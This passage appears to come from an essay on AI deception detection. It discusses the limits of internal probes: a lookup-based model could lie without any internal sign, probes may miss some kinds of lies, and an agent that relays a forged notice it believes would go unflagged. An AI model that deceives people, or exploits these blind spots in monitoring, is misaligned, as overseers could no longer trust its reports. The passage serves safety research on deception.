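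*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the more basic question of whether anything consistent happens inside a model whenever it deceives. It describes a hypothetical model that only looks up stored answers, and so could give false answers without any internal sign distinguishing them from true ones. Real models compute their answers, so a sign may exist, but a probe that finds it in one kind of lie may miss another kind. For now, probes are more useful for alerting developers to possible deception than for testing sincerity as part of a communication standard.

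Even a reliable probe would need access to the model's internals. Like MABLE, it would therefore help a company test its own agent but would be no use to the company's customers. The probe would probably not flag an agent that had passed on a forged delivery notice, because that agent would believe what it sent.
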